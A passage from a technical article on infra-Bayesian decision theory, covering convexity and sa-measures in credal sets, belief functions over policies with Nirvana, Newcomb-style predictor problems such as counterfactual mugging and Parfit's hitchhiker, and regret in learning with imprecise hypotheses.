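The *convex hull* adds averages of existing members. An average of two pairs gives each act the average of their two values, which can't be lower than both. Upper completion adds every sum of a member and an sa-measure, and such a sum gives each act at least the value that the original member gave it. Closure adds limit points, where the value of an act is the limit of its values at nearby members. If the urn's credal set left out its endpoints, $p = 0$ and $p = 2/3$, a bet on black would still have a worst-case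 value of 0, because the remaining values of $p$ come as close to 0 as we like.

With infinitely many states, the argument for closure requires continuous payoffs. Suppose an agent thinks that a light will turn green at some step, but has Knightian uncertainty about which. The agent's set contains one measure for each step. Closing the set adds the measure under which the light never turns green. If a bet pays $\gamma^n$ when the light turns green at step $n$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the infimum is 0 with or without the extra measure. But a bet that pays 1 if the light ever turns green is worth 1 under every original measure and 0 under the new one. Infradistributions assign values only to continuous acts, and this bet isn't continuous, because however long the light has stayed red, the bet could still pay either 0 or 1.

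Once we have applied all three operations, nothing more can be added for free. Suppose the pair $M$ lies outside a closed, convex and upper-complete set $B$. A hyperplane then separates them, so some linear function gives $M$ a lower value than it gives any member of $B$. With finitely many states, the function has the form

$$(m, b) \;\mapsto\; \sum_\omega g(\omega)\, m(\omega) + c\,b$$

The functional separating $M$ from $B$ can't be negative on any sa-measure, because otherwise we could add larger and larger multiples of that sa-measure to a member of $B$ and push its value below that of $M$. Applying the functional to a unit of weight at $\omega$ gives $g(\omega) \geq 0$, and applying it to a weight of −1 at $\omega$ with an offset of 1 gives $g(\omega) \leq c$. So $g$ is $c$ times an act with payoffs between 0 and 1, and adding $M$ to $B$ would lower that act's worst-case value. Two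 different closed, convex and upper-complete sets must therefore give different worst-case values to at least one act.

Credal sets have the same feature, which is why Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms single out one closed convex set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* notes that an agent's buying prices for bets may fit several distinct sets of probabilities if the sets need not be closed and convex. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) gives a formula for the closed convex set: it contains every measure under which each act's expectation is at least its lower expectation.

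### What signed measures do to the urn

If every minimal point has to be free of negative weights, it may seem odd to let signed measures into the set at all. The urn shows what they are for. When yellow pays 1, we can split each of the updated pairs, written as (red, black; offset), into two terms:

$$\big(\tfrac{1}{3},\ p;\ \tfrac{2}{3} - p\big) \;=\; \big(\tfrac{1}{3},\ \tfrac{2}{3};\ 0\big) \;+\; \big(0,\ -(\tfrac{2}{3} - p);\ \tfrac{2}{3} - p\big)$$

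The second term is an sa-measure whose offset exactly covers its negative weight. The segment of urns therefore has a single minimal point, an ordinary probability measure that gives red 1/3 and black 2/3. As long as payoffs stay between 0 and 1, the agent acts as though it were certain of those probabilities. If we could add only a-measures, which have no negative weights, we could not get from one urn in the segment to another, and two beliefs that lead to all the same choices would count as different.

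Repeating the exercise for other payoffs on yellow explains why the infra-Bayesian values in the previous section matched those from the Dempster-Shafer rule in one game and those from naive Bayes updating in another.

| Payoff on yellow | Updated and rescaled pairs (red, black; offset) | Minimal points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1/3,\ p;\ 2/3 - p)$ | only $p = 2/3$, which is $(1/3,\ 2/3;\ 0)$ |
| 1/2 | $(1/2,\ 3p/2;\ 1/2 - 3p/4)$ | all of them |
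| 0 | $(1,\ 3p;\ 0)$ | only $p = 0$, which is $(1,\ 0;\ 0)$ |

In the first and last rows, the belief reduces to the single measure that the simpler rule would have kept. In the middle row, moving from one urn to another either lowers the offset or raises it while removing twice that amount of weight from black, so no urn makes another redundant.

The collapse is safe only for the acts the theory admits. Ana had bet on black in the game where yellow pays 1, and she refused to pay 0.40 for another ticket on black. Holding both would pay her 1.6 on black, which is outside the range from 0 to 1. If she had kept only the minimal point, she would have valued the two together at about 0.93 instead of 0.53, and bought the ticket. To handle offers like this, an agent has to set its utility scale at the start so that the best conceivable outcome is 1, or use a different kind of upper completion.

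One alternative is to let payoffs be any nonnegative number, so that upper completion can add only a-measures. The other is to let them be any bounded number, positive or negative, so that it can add only extra offset. In both cases every urn in the segment is minimal, and Ana's refusal stands. Kosoy and Appel changed their minds several times about which version to prefer. Their later work allows any bounded payoff, partly because the sets then contain no signed measures and several ways of combining beliefs work better.

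### The same belief as a function

An infradistribution also has a second description, as the function $h$ that gives each act its worst-case value. We can go from the set to the function by taking the infimum, and back again by collecting every pair that never gives an act less than $h$ does:

$$h(f) = \inf_{(m,b) \in H} \big[m(f) + b\big] \qquad\qquad H = \big\{(m,b) : m(f) + b \geq h(f) \text{ for every act } f\big\}$$

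By the second formula, the smallest offset a measure $m$ can have in the set is the largest value of $h(f) - m(f)$ over all acts $f$. Up to a change of sign, this is the *Legendre-Fenchel transform* of $h$, a standard tool of convex analysis that describes a curved surface by the flat planes touching it. Converting an infradistribution to the function $h$ and back returns the same set.

| Condition on the set | What it means for the function |
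|---|---|
| Nonempty | every admissible act has a finite value |
| Closed and convex | $h$ is concave, and the route back recovers the original set |
| Upper complete | acts with payoffs outside [0, 1] get the value $-\infty$ |
| Positive minimal points | raising a payoff never lowers the value |
| Bounded minimal points | the value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in payoffs |
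| Weaker boundedness | $h$ is uniformly continuous |
| Normalised | $h(0) = 0$ and $h(1) = 1$ |

A functional is *concave* if it values a mixture of two acts at least as highly as the same mixture of their values. Gilboa and Schmeidler called this preference for hedging uncertainty aversion. An infimum of linear functions is concave even if the set it is taken over is not convex. Convexity is needed to recover the original set from the functional.

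The middle row of the urn table gives an example that we can write out in full. If yellow pays 1/2 and an act pays $x$ on red and $y$ on black, its value after "not yellow" is

$$h(x, y) = \tfrac{x}{2} + \min\!\big(y,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The payoff on black adds to $h$ in full up to 1/2, the amount yellow would have paid, and any excess adds nothing. The graph of $h$ therefore has two flat faces that meet at $y = 1/2$. One is $x/2 + y$, from the urn with no yellow balls, and the other is $x/2 + 1/2$, from the urn with no black balls.

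This function is not the lower expectation of any credal set. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, halving all the payoffs halves an act's value, but here a bet that pays 1/2 on black is worth as much as a bet that pays 1. An infradistribution need not scale with payoffs, and adding $c$ to every payoff need not add $c$ to the value. It is still concave, and raising payoffs never lowers the value. An ordinary probability measure is the special case in which $h$ is linear.

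### Where the consistency comes from

The proof that the infra-Bayesian agent keeps its plan works on each pair separately, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the set.

For example, suppose the agent knows that the urn has either no black balls or no yellow ones. Its belief contains two measures, with $p = 0$ and $p = 2/3$, and it isn't convex. In the original credal set, which was closed and convex, one of these two measures was already a worst case for every bet in the urn game. The lower expectations are therefore the same for both sets, before and after the news. As with the original set, if yellow pays 1, the agent with offsets keeps its plan to bet on black, while the agent with prior-by-prior updating abandons it.

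Pasting adds two measures to the two-measure set, one for an urn with 10 red, 20 black and 60 yellow balls and one for an urn with 90 red balls. The four measures are closed under pasting for this announcement. They still don't form a convex set, yet an agent that updates them prior by prior makes a plan it will keep. It plans to bet on red, because the lower expectation of "black or yellow" has fallen from 2/3 to 0.

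So convexity is neither sufficient nor necessary for dynamic consistency. Lower expectations determine a maxmin agent's ranking both before and after prior-by-prior updating, at least when every measure gives the event positive probability. Taking the convex hull preserves all lower expectations, so it also preserves both rankings and any conflict between them. Pasting can remove the conflict only because it changes some lower expectations.

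### Randomised choice and storage

Convexity does do some work when the agent can randomise. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, which is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent can take a unit bet on heads or on tails. Either bet is worth 0.2 at worst. Tossing a separate fair coin to choose between them is worth 1/2 for both values of $\theta$, and the agent can't do better. The *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved for zero-sum games, states that for a closed convex set $C$ and finitely many states and acts

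$$\max_{\sigma}\, \min_{P \in C} E_P[\sigma] \;=\; \min_{P \in C}\, \max_{f} E_P[f]$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over mixtures of the available acts. If $C$ contains every $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.8, both sides equal 1/2, and the measure that achieves the minimum on the right is $\theta = 1/2$. With only the two original values, the left side is still 1/2, but the right side is 0.8, because one of the bets is worth 0.8 whichever value is correct.

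The convex set thus contains a single measure under which the agent's cautious choice also maximises expected utility. The first step of Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rule is to find such a measure, so the rule needs the averages that convexity adds, even though they don't affect any lower expectation.

A convex set may contain infinitely many points, but we can often describe it by its corners. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent that stores only the *extremal* minimal points, the ones that aren't averages of other minimal points. Because the update is linear before rescaling, it sends straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners. In the urn game where yellow pays 1/2, the program would need to store just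 two pairs, for $p = 0$ and $p = 2/3$. The update can make a corner redundant, as when yellow pays 1 and only one of the two pairs remains minimal.

The same simplification works for ordinary credal sets. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) treats sets of probabilities as partial information that a computer can refine step by step, with smaller sets carrying more information. It shows how to approximate any compact convex set by *polytopes*, which are convex sets with finitely many corners, and compute bounds on probabilities from the corners alone. This works for conditional probabilities too, because a ratio of two linear functions takes its lowest value on a line segment at one of the ends.

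One of their examples is a medical test. Between 1% and 5% of patients have the disease, the test detects it in 85% to 95% of those who do, and it gives a false positive in 1% to 10% of those who don't. These three ranges define a polytope with eight corners. The lowest probability of disease after a positive result comes from the corner with the rarest disease, the least sensitive test and the most false positives:

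$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.85}{0.01 \times 0.85 + 0.99 \times 0.10} \approx 0.079$$

The opposite corner gives the highest, about 0.833. Taking the midpoint of every range gives about 0.336.

Edalat and colleagues call any nonempty compact set of probabilities a credal set and treat the convex ones as a special case. Other recent work, such as *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025), requires credal sets to be convex. The choice of definition is a matter of convenience if an agent ranks options by their worst-case expected value, but under other decision rules it affects what the agent may choose.

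### When averaging two models changes the choice

An agent offered the bets on the coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8 might also be offered a sure payoff of 0.55. A maxmin agent takes the sure payoff whether or not its set includes the averages. Under E-admissibility, an option is permissible only if it is best under some member of the set. The bet on tails is worth 0.8 if $\theta$ is 0.2, and the bet on heads is worth 0.8 if $\theta$ is 0.8, so an agent with the two-member set must reject the sure payoff. With the convex hull, the agent may take it, because it is best for any $\theta$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

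Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* (2009) that such choices can distinguish any two different sets of probabilities. To test whether an agent's set contains a particular measure $p$ that gives every state a positive probability, let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest of these probabilities. Offer the agent a sure $p_{\min}$ along with one bet for each state $j$, which pays $p_{\min}/p_j$ if $j$ occurs and nothing otherwise. Under $p$, every option has expected value $p_{\min}$, so no bet is better than the sure payoff. Any other measure gives some state a higher probability than $p$ does, which makes the bet on that state better than the sure payoff. The sure payoff is therefore permissible exactly when $p$ is in the set. For the coin, offering a sure 0.5 against unit bets on heads and tails tests whether the agent's set contains $\theta = 0.5$.

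Comparing acts two at a time can't reveal the difference between a set and its convex hull, because an act that beats another under every member of the set also beats it under every average of members. Theories built on pairwise preference, such as Bewley's, therefore don't need the distinction.

The case against convexity becomes stronger when the agent has a view about independence. Suppose two models both say that successive tosses are independent, one with a bias of 0.2 towards heads and the other with 0.8. They give two heads in a row probabilities of 0.04 and 0.64. Their equal mixture gives it

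$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.04) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.64) = 0.34$$

but gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss, so independence would require 0.25. The convex hull therefore contains measures that make the tosses dependent, although both original models deny it.

Seidenfeld and colleagues object that convex sets can make irrelevant information look valuable when a decision depends on only one of two independent events. For instance, suppose the agent sees the first toss before it chooses between a sure 0.55 and unit bets on the second toss. Under either original model, seeing the first toss is worth nothing. Under the mixture, a head raises the probability of another head to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, and a tail does the same for another tail. The agent can then expect 0.68 instead of 0.55, so under the mixture it would pay up to 0.13 to see the first toss. E-admissibility permits this payment if the set includes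 the mixture, but not if it contains only the two original models.

Levi, who made convexity a requirement on rational belief, knew that it clashes with independence. He defended it by treating the members of a credal set as the probability functions that the agent hasn't ruled out for evaluating its options, rather than as rival hypotheses, one of which is true. On his view, an agent that suspends judgement between two of these functions should not rule out the compromises between them, and weighted averages are the natural compromises. An agent that permits probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for an event but forbids 0.5 has ruled out such a compromise while claiming to suspend judgement.

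He also had a different account of irrelevance. As *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* explains, Levi called one variable *confirmationally irrelevant* to another if learning its value leaves the set of probabilities for the other unchanged. The two tosses pass this test even with the convex hull. If a mixture puts weight $\lambda$ on the model with bias 0.8, seeing heads changes the weight to

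$$\lambda' = \frac{0.8\,\lambda}{0.2 + 0.6\,\lambda}$$

As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, so does $\lambda'$. The probability of heads on the second toss can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, both before and after the first toss. Updating on the first toss changes the probabilities that individual members assign to the second, but the set of those probabilities stays the same.

Seidenfeld and colleagues can answer that E-admissibility evaluates options under one member of the set at a time, so paying to look can still be permissible if some member treats the tosses as dependent. Their axioms for choice don't require the set to be convex either. The axioms include the requirement that a rejected option stays rejected when options are added or other rejected options are removed. Choice by E-admissibility satisfies the axioms for every nonempty set of probabilities, so anyone who wants convexity has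 to argue for it separately.

Levi's argument is persuasive when the agent is undecided about a single number, but weaker when the agent has accepted a structural claim, such as independence, and is undecided about the rest. For example, two engineers may disagree about how often a valve fails but agree that two valves fail independently. Averaging their joint distributions gives an intermediate failure rate, but it also introduces a correlation that neither engineer proposed. If the coin has one fixed but unknown bias, though, the first toss is evidence about the second, so the correlation in the mixture is appropriate. Updating the two-member set prior by prior can't teach the agent anything about the bias, because each member keeps its own bias whatever the tosses show.

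## What happens when the environment responds to the agent's policy?

The infra-Bayesian update preserves whatever plan the agent started with, so the agent has to start with a good one. In the urn game, the agent's plan has no effect on the balls, but some environments contain people or machines that predict what the agent would do and act on the prediction. The agent then needs a belief about what will happen under each plan it could adopt.

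### Beliefs about whole policies

A *history* is a sequence of alternating actions and observations, and a *policy* specifies what the agent does after every history it could reach. Appel's *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020) represents the agent's belief as a *belief function* $\Theta$. For each policy $\pi$, it gives a set $\Theta(\pi)$ of a-measures over the histories that can occur under $\pi$. If $U$ is the agent's utility function over histories, the value of a policy is

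$$V(\pi) = \min_{(m,b) \in \Theta(\pi)} \big[\,m(U) + b\,\big]$$

and the agent adopts the policy with the highest value.

Each $\Theta(\pi)$ is an infradistribution, except that it may not be normalised. Normalising each set separately would stretch the values of some policies more than others and could change their ranking. The theory therefore applies the same rescaling to all the sets, so that the lowest value of a constant payoff of 0 under any policy is 0, and the highest value of a constant payoff of 1 is 1.

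The earlier example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS gives a simple belief function. For each policy, $\Theta(\pi)$ contains one measure from each environment, along with their averages and other points that don't affect worst-case values.

The theory also requires that what a policy would do in the distant future has little effect on what happens now, which ensures that a best policy exists. A predictor may look 100 rounds ahead, but today's reward can't depend on whether the agent would behave a certain way forever.

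### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs

An *environment* $e$ gives the probability of each possible next observation, based on the history so far and the agent's latest action. Let $\pi \cdot e$ be the distribution over histories that results when an agent with policy $\pi$ acts in $e$. A belief function is *causal* if it comes from a set $S$ of environments, each with a weight $\lambda$ and an offset $b$:

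$$\Theta(\pi) = \big\{\,(\lambda\,(\pi \cdot e),\ b) : (\lambda e, b) \in S\,\big\}$$

The policy then affects what happens only through the actions the agent takes. The belief function for COPY and REVERSE HEADS is causal.

A *pseudocausal* belief function satisfies a weaker condition. Let $F(\pi)$ be the set of histories compatible with $\pi$, and let $\operatorname{supp}(m)$ be the set of histories to which $m$ gives positive weight. For all policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

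$$(m,b) \in \Theta(\pi) \ \text{ and } \ \operatorname{supp}(m) \subseteq F(\pi') \quad \Longrightarrow \quad (m,b) \in \Theta(\pi')$$

If two policies differ only in situations to which a measure $m$ assigns probability zero, then $m$ must be possible under both or neither. We can therefore describe a pseudocausal belief with a single collection of measures over histories. Adopting a policy removes every measure that gives positive weight to an action the policy would not take.

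Every causal belief meets this condition, because an environment that responds only to actions can't react to a difference in policy that never affects what the agent does. An *acausal* belief function need not meet it, because it can let outcomes depend on the agent's policy in any way the general requirements allow, including on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises.

### A reward for defying the prediction

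In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, the transparent box contains a prize of 1. A predictor has already put a prize of 10 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. We assume for now that the predictor is always right.

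Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in them. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the contents and recommends taking only one box.

A maxmin agent that is merely unsure whether the opaque box is full also takes both, since one box is worth 0 at worst and two are worth 1. This belief leaves out the link between the prediction and the choice. *Nirvana*, an imaginary outcome with infinite reward, restores the link while using only environments that respond to actions:

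1. For each policy the agent could have, write down a copy of the environment in which the predictor has predicted that policy.
2. If the agent acts as predicted, the copy pays what the problem says it should.
3. If the agent ever acts differently, the history ends in Nirvana.
4. Put all the copies into one set, with Knightian uncertainty about which is the real one, and rate each policy by its worst case.

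| Policy | Copy that predicts one box | Copy that predicts two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one box | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| take two boxes | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

A copy that ends in Nirvana never gives the minimum, so each policy gets the value it has when the prediction is correct. The agent takes one box and receives 10.

The theory requires every $\Theta(\pi)$ to contain at least one a-measure that gives Nirvana no weight. No policy therefore has an infinite worst-case value, and the agent has no reason to pursue the infinite reward. But the uncertainty about the copies must be Knightian, because an agent that gave each copy a probability of 1/2 would assign both policies an infinite expected reward and have no basis for choosing between them.

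*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later post in Gelb's series, gets the same effect without an infinite reward. Its agent minimises worst-case expected loss, and an action that contradicts the prediction removes probability from the calculation. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction and adds no loss, so contradicting the prediction is as good as receiving the best possible payoff. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to a Nirvana reward of 1.

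### What translation preserves

Removing every measure that gives Nirvana positive weight turns a causal belief function into a pseudocausal one. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is then always full if the agent takes one box and always empty if it takes two.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that the translation also works in the other direction. One can make any pseudocausal belief function causal by adding Nirvana, and removing Nirvana recovers the original exactly. Since Nirvana never affects the worst case, every policy keeps its value for every utility function, so the agent's choices stay the same.

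Removing Nirvana from a causal belief function and then adding it back may produce a different set of environments, but it doesn't change the value of any policy. Two belief functions that satisfy the theory's conditions give the same value for each policy and utility function exactly when they are identical once Nirvana is removed.

People who find Nirvana contrived can therefore use the pseudocausal form, but Appel thinks the causal form offers a better chance of finding usable algorithms.

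### Counterfactual mugging

In *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* models this with two copies of the environment, one for each prediction. On a scale where losing 100 is worth 0 and gaining 10,000 is worth 1, breaking even is worth 100/10,100, or about 0.01. Paying is worth $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ if the predictor expects payment, and refusing is worth about 0.01 if the predictor expects refusal. With an infinite Nirvana, these are the worst cases for the two policies, so the best policy is to pay.

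Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent updates on this. In each copy, the update adds the value of the tails branch to the offset.

| Choice after heads | Copy that is worst for this choice | Value from heads | Offset from tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | predicts payment | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| refuse | predicts refusal | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The agent pays, though it can no longer receive the 10,000. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, because the agent already knows how the coin landed and paying only loses money.

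In the urn game, each urn's offset was the same whichever colour the agent later bet on. Here, whether the agent pays determines which copies avoid Nirvana, and those copies have different offsets. The reward in a branch that didn't happen therefore counts in favour of paying now.

This makes the agent behave as *updateless decision theory* recommends. That theory tells an agent to find the policy with the highest expected utility as judged before any observations, and to act on it whatever it then observes. Let $S$ be a set of environments that may respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions, with a common limit on how much distant changes in the policy can matter. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that one can convert $S$ into an acausal belief function $\Theta$ for which

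$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{e \in S} E_{\pi \cdot e}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\ V(\pi)$$

The left side selects the policies with the best worst-case expected utility over $S$. If $S$ contains a single environment, these are the policies that updateless decision theory recommends. A second theorem extends the update's dynamic consistency from acts to policies.

An infra-Bayesian agent sometimes rejects an action that would be good news. In *XOR blackmail*, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost a million dollars. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for 1,000 dollars only in two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment is evidence that the house has no termites. But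 an owner with that policy receives the letter whenever there are no termites, and loses an average of $0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}990$ dollars. An owner who refuses loses an average of 10,000 dollars. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, as causal decision theory also recommends.

These results don't settle whether paying the mugger is rational. That still depends on whether the agent should obey its past self. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* also concedes that its treatment of these problems cheats in a sense, because the agent begins with the correct hypothesis about the predictor.

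### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the *Parfit's hitchhiker* problem, an agent is stranded in a desert. A driver offers a lift to the city in exchange for payment on arrival. The driver is good at predicting people and takes only those who seem likely to pay. Once in the city, the agent would be better off keeping its money.

Appel gives figures for a driver who is right 99% of the time. Surviving without paying is worth 0.5, surviving and paying is worth 0.4, and dying in the desert is worth 0. In the acausal form, $\Theta$ lists what happens under each policy:

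- An agent that would pay survives and pays with probability 0.99 and dies with probability 0.01, so its policy is worth $0.99 \times 0.4 = 0.396$.
- An agent that would refuse dies with probability 0.99 and survives without paying with probability 0.01, so its policy is worth $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$.

When the agent reaches the city, the update moves the value of the desert branch into the offset. Death is worth 0, so this adds nothing. The two values remain 0.396 and 0.005, so the agent pays.

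The causal translation has one copy in which the agent is predicted to pay and one in which it is predicted to refuse. The agent reaches the city with probability 0.99 in the first copy and 0.01 in the second. Let $N$ be the reward for contradicting the prediction.

| Policy | Copy that predicts payment | Copy that predicts refusal | Worst case if $N = 100$ | Worst case if $N = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
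| pay | 0.396 | $0.01N$ | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| refuse | $0.99N$ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The translation reproduces the original values with $N = 100$ but not with $N = 1$. An agent that would pay can contradict a prediction of refusal only if it reaches the city, which has a probability of 0.01 in that copy. With $N = 1$, the expected reward for doing so is only 0.01, so the worst case is the wrong prediction.

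The agent still prefers to pay, but only by a small margin, so an extra option can change its choice. Suppose it could also try to walk out of the desert, with a 20% chance of surviving without paying anyone. Walking is worth 0.1. With $N = 1$, the translation values taking the lift and paying at only 0.01, so the agent prefers to walk, even though taking the lift and paying is really worth 0.396.

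If the driver is a perfect predictor, the agent is indifferent between the two policies even if $N$ is infinite. In the copy that predicts refusal, the agent has no chance of reaching the city, so it can never prove the driver wrong. Both policies therefore have a worst-case value of 0.

The belief about the perfect driver isn't pseudocausal. Under the policy of refusing, the agent is certain to die in the desert. That outcome is also compatible with the policy of paying, since the agent never reaches the city, where it would have to pay or refuse. Pseudocausality would therefore require the belief to allow certain death under the policy of paying too, but a perfect driver rescues everyone who would pay.

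### When the translation is fair

These cases suggest a fairness condition for problems that involve a predictor. If Nirvana has infinite reward, an agent facing a wrong prediction must have some chance of reaching a situation in which it acts differently from the prediction. If the reward is finite, the chance must also be large enough. Let $v$ be a policy's value when the prediction is right. Under a wrong prediction, let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the agent contradicts it, and let $u$ be the expected utility from all other outcomes. The worst case ignores the wrong prediction when

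$$\varepsilon N + u \;\geq\; v$$

In Newcomb's problem, $\varepsilon$ is 1, because the agent always gets to choose. In counterfactual mugging, $\varepsilon$ is 1/2, because an agent that would pay has a 1/2 chance of proving a prediction of refusal wrong. With $N = 1$, the left side of the condition is about 0.505 and the right side is 0.5, so it holds narrowly. For the hitchhiker with the 99% accurate driver, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $u$ is 0 and $v$ is 0.396, so $N$ would have to be at least 39.6 for the condition to hold.

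Perfect prediction does not always violate the condition. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* distinguishes two kinds of sacrifice. In the first, an agent makes a bad situation worse so that the situation doesn't arise. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to give in, the situation arises and the agent can prove the prediction wrong. In the second, an agent makes a good situation worse so that the situation can arise, as the hitchhiker does by paying after the rescue. A wrong prediction then keeps the agent out of the situation where it could have proved the prediction wrong.

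In Appel's repair for perfect predictors, the copy with the wrong prediction gives the agent an infinitesimal chance of reaching Nirvana, and the theory counts even that chance as infinitely valuable. That copy is then no longer the worst case, so paying the perfect driver is worth 0.4 again. With this addition, every acausal belief function can be translated into environments that respond only to actions, and removing Nirvana recovers the original. An agent can also avoid the problem by keeping its belief in acausal form.

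Repeating the problem helps if the predictor makes occasional mistakes. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise, it fills the box by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. In a single round, an agent that would take only the full second box may have little chance of exposing a wrong prediction. But if the predictor makes the same wrong prediction in $n$ rounds, the chance that the agent never gets to expose it is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 0, this chance approaches 0 as $n$ grows, and the average loss that the best policy can guarantee approaches what it would be if every prediction were right. Repetition doesn't help if $\varepsilon$ is 0, because the chance stays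 at 1.

The post proves a general theorem of this kind for problems that meet its own version of pseudocausality, which requires a best policy $\pi^*$ such that any policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with $\pi^*$ is also a best policy. The hitchhiker problem with a perfect driver fails this condition too, because refusing to pay leads only to death in the desert, which is compatible with the policy of paying, but refusing isn't a best policy.

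### A test with an imperfect predictor

Aryal and colleagues (2026) ran their implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem with the payoffs 10, 0, 11 and 1.

| Agent takes | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| one box | 10 | 0 |
| two boxes | 11 | 1 |

The agent's policy is a probability $p$ of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$, between 0.5 and 1, sees the policy and predicts one box with probability

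$$q = p\,(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this equals $p$, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 1/2 whatever the policy. The opaque box contributes $10q$ to the expected reward and the transparent box contributes $1 - p$, so the total is

$$10q + (1 - p) \;=\; 11 - 10\alpha + p\,(20\alpha - 11)$$

The coefficient of $p$ changes sign at $\alpha = 0.55$. The best policy is always to take two boxes below that accuracy and always to take one above it. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. The agent picked the best policy at each accuracy tested, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the theoretical optimum.

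Standard reinforcement learning can fail on policy-dependent problems. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, in these environments, agents that learn a value for each action can settle only on *ratifiable* policies. A policy is ratifiable if it remains best once the predictor expects it. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because an agent that knows the box is full would get 11 by taking both. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this problem by evaluating complete policies.

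However, the agent was given all the payoffs and the predictor's exact accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and it did not update on what it observed. Each policy therefore had a single expected reward, with no set of possibilities to take a minimum over. Any program that maximised the formula above would have made the same choices. The test shows that the software can handle rewards that depend on a policy, but it doesn't test how the software handles imprecise beliefs.

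Taking one box in Newcomb's problem does not distinguish infra-Bayesian decision theory from evidential decision theory, which also takes one box when the predictor is accurate enough. Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent takes one box for the right reason, but supporting that claim requires problems on which the two theories disagree, such as XOR blackmail. Aryal and colleagues also report optimal behaviour in several other policy-dependent games, some of which require the agent to randomise.

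To add imprecise beliefs to the test, suppose the agent knows only that $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Always taking one box earns $10\alpha$, which is 5 at worst, and always taking two earns $11 - 10\alpha$, which is 2 at worst. If the agent sets $p = 1/2$, it earns 5.5 on average whatever the predictor's accuracy. A maxmin agent would therefore toss a fair coin, whereas a Bayesian agent would prefer one of the pure policies unless its expected value for $\alpha$ was exactly 0.55.

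## Can an agent with imprecise hypotheses learn, and at what cost?

In the examples so far, the agent started with a correct, if vague, description of its situation. A learner has to find out which description is correct while its choices are already affecting its reward. Learning theorists score a learner by its *regret*, the amount by which its total reward falls short of a stated benchmark. They calculate regret over the whole run, as judged from the first round, so the learner's later choices have to fit the plan it started with.

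An agent that abandons its plans can fail this test even when it has nothing to learn. Suppose it plays the urn game $T$ times, with yellow always paying 1, and knows that the owner may refill the urn before each draw with any mixture that includes 30 red balls. If it bets on black whenever it hears "not yellow", it wins two thirds of the games on average, whatever the owner does. If it updates prior by prior, it switches to red, and an owner who leaves out the yellow balls can reduce its share of wins to one third. Its regret is then $T/3$, measured against the 2/3 per game it could have secured. More experience doesn't help, because the agent already knows the correct hypothesis.

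One remedy is to treat a whole policy as a single choice. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, allow an "action" to be a policy for an entire episode and an "observation" to be everything that happens in that episode. The agent then cannot change its policy within an episode. Between episodes, it follows an algorithm with a guarantee that covers the whole run. This provides the consistency required for learning theory without the infra-Bayesian update.

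### Many vague hypotheses, or one

A learner also needs more than one hypothesis. If it puts everything it considers possible into a single credal set and assumes the worst can happen on every round, it can't learn from past observations.

Aryal and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with two slot-machine arms that pay 1 or 0 on each pull. The first arm's chance of paying lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks new chances within these ranges at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm paid more often for a thousand steps. Aryal and colleagues defend this behaviour by arguing that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its chances once the agent switched.

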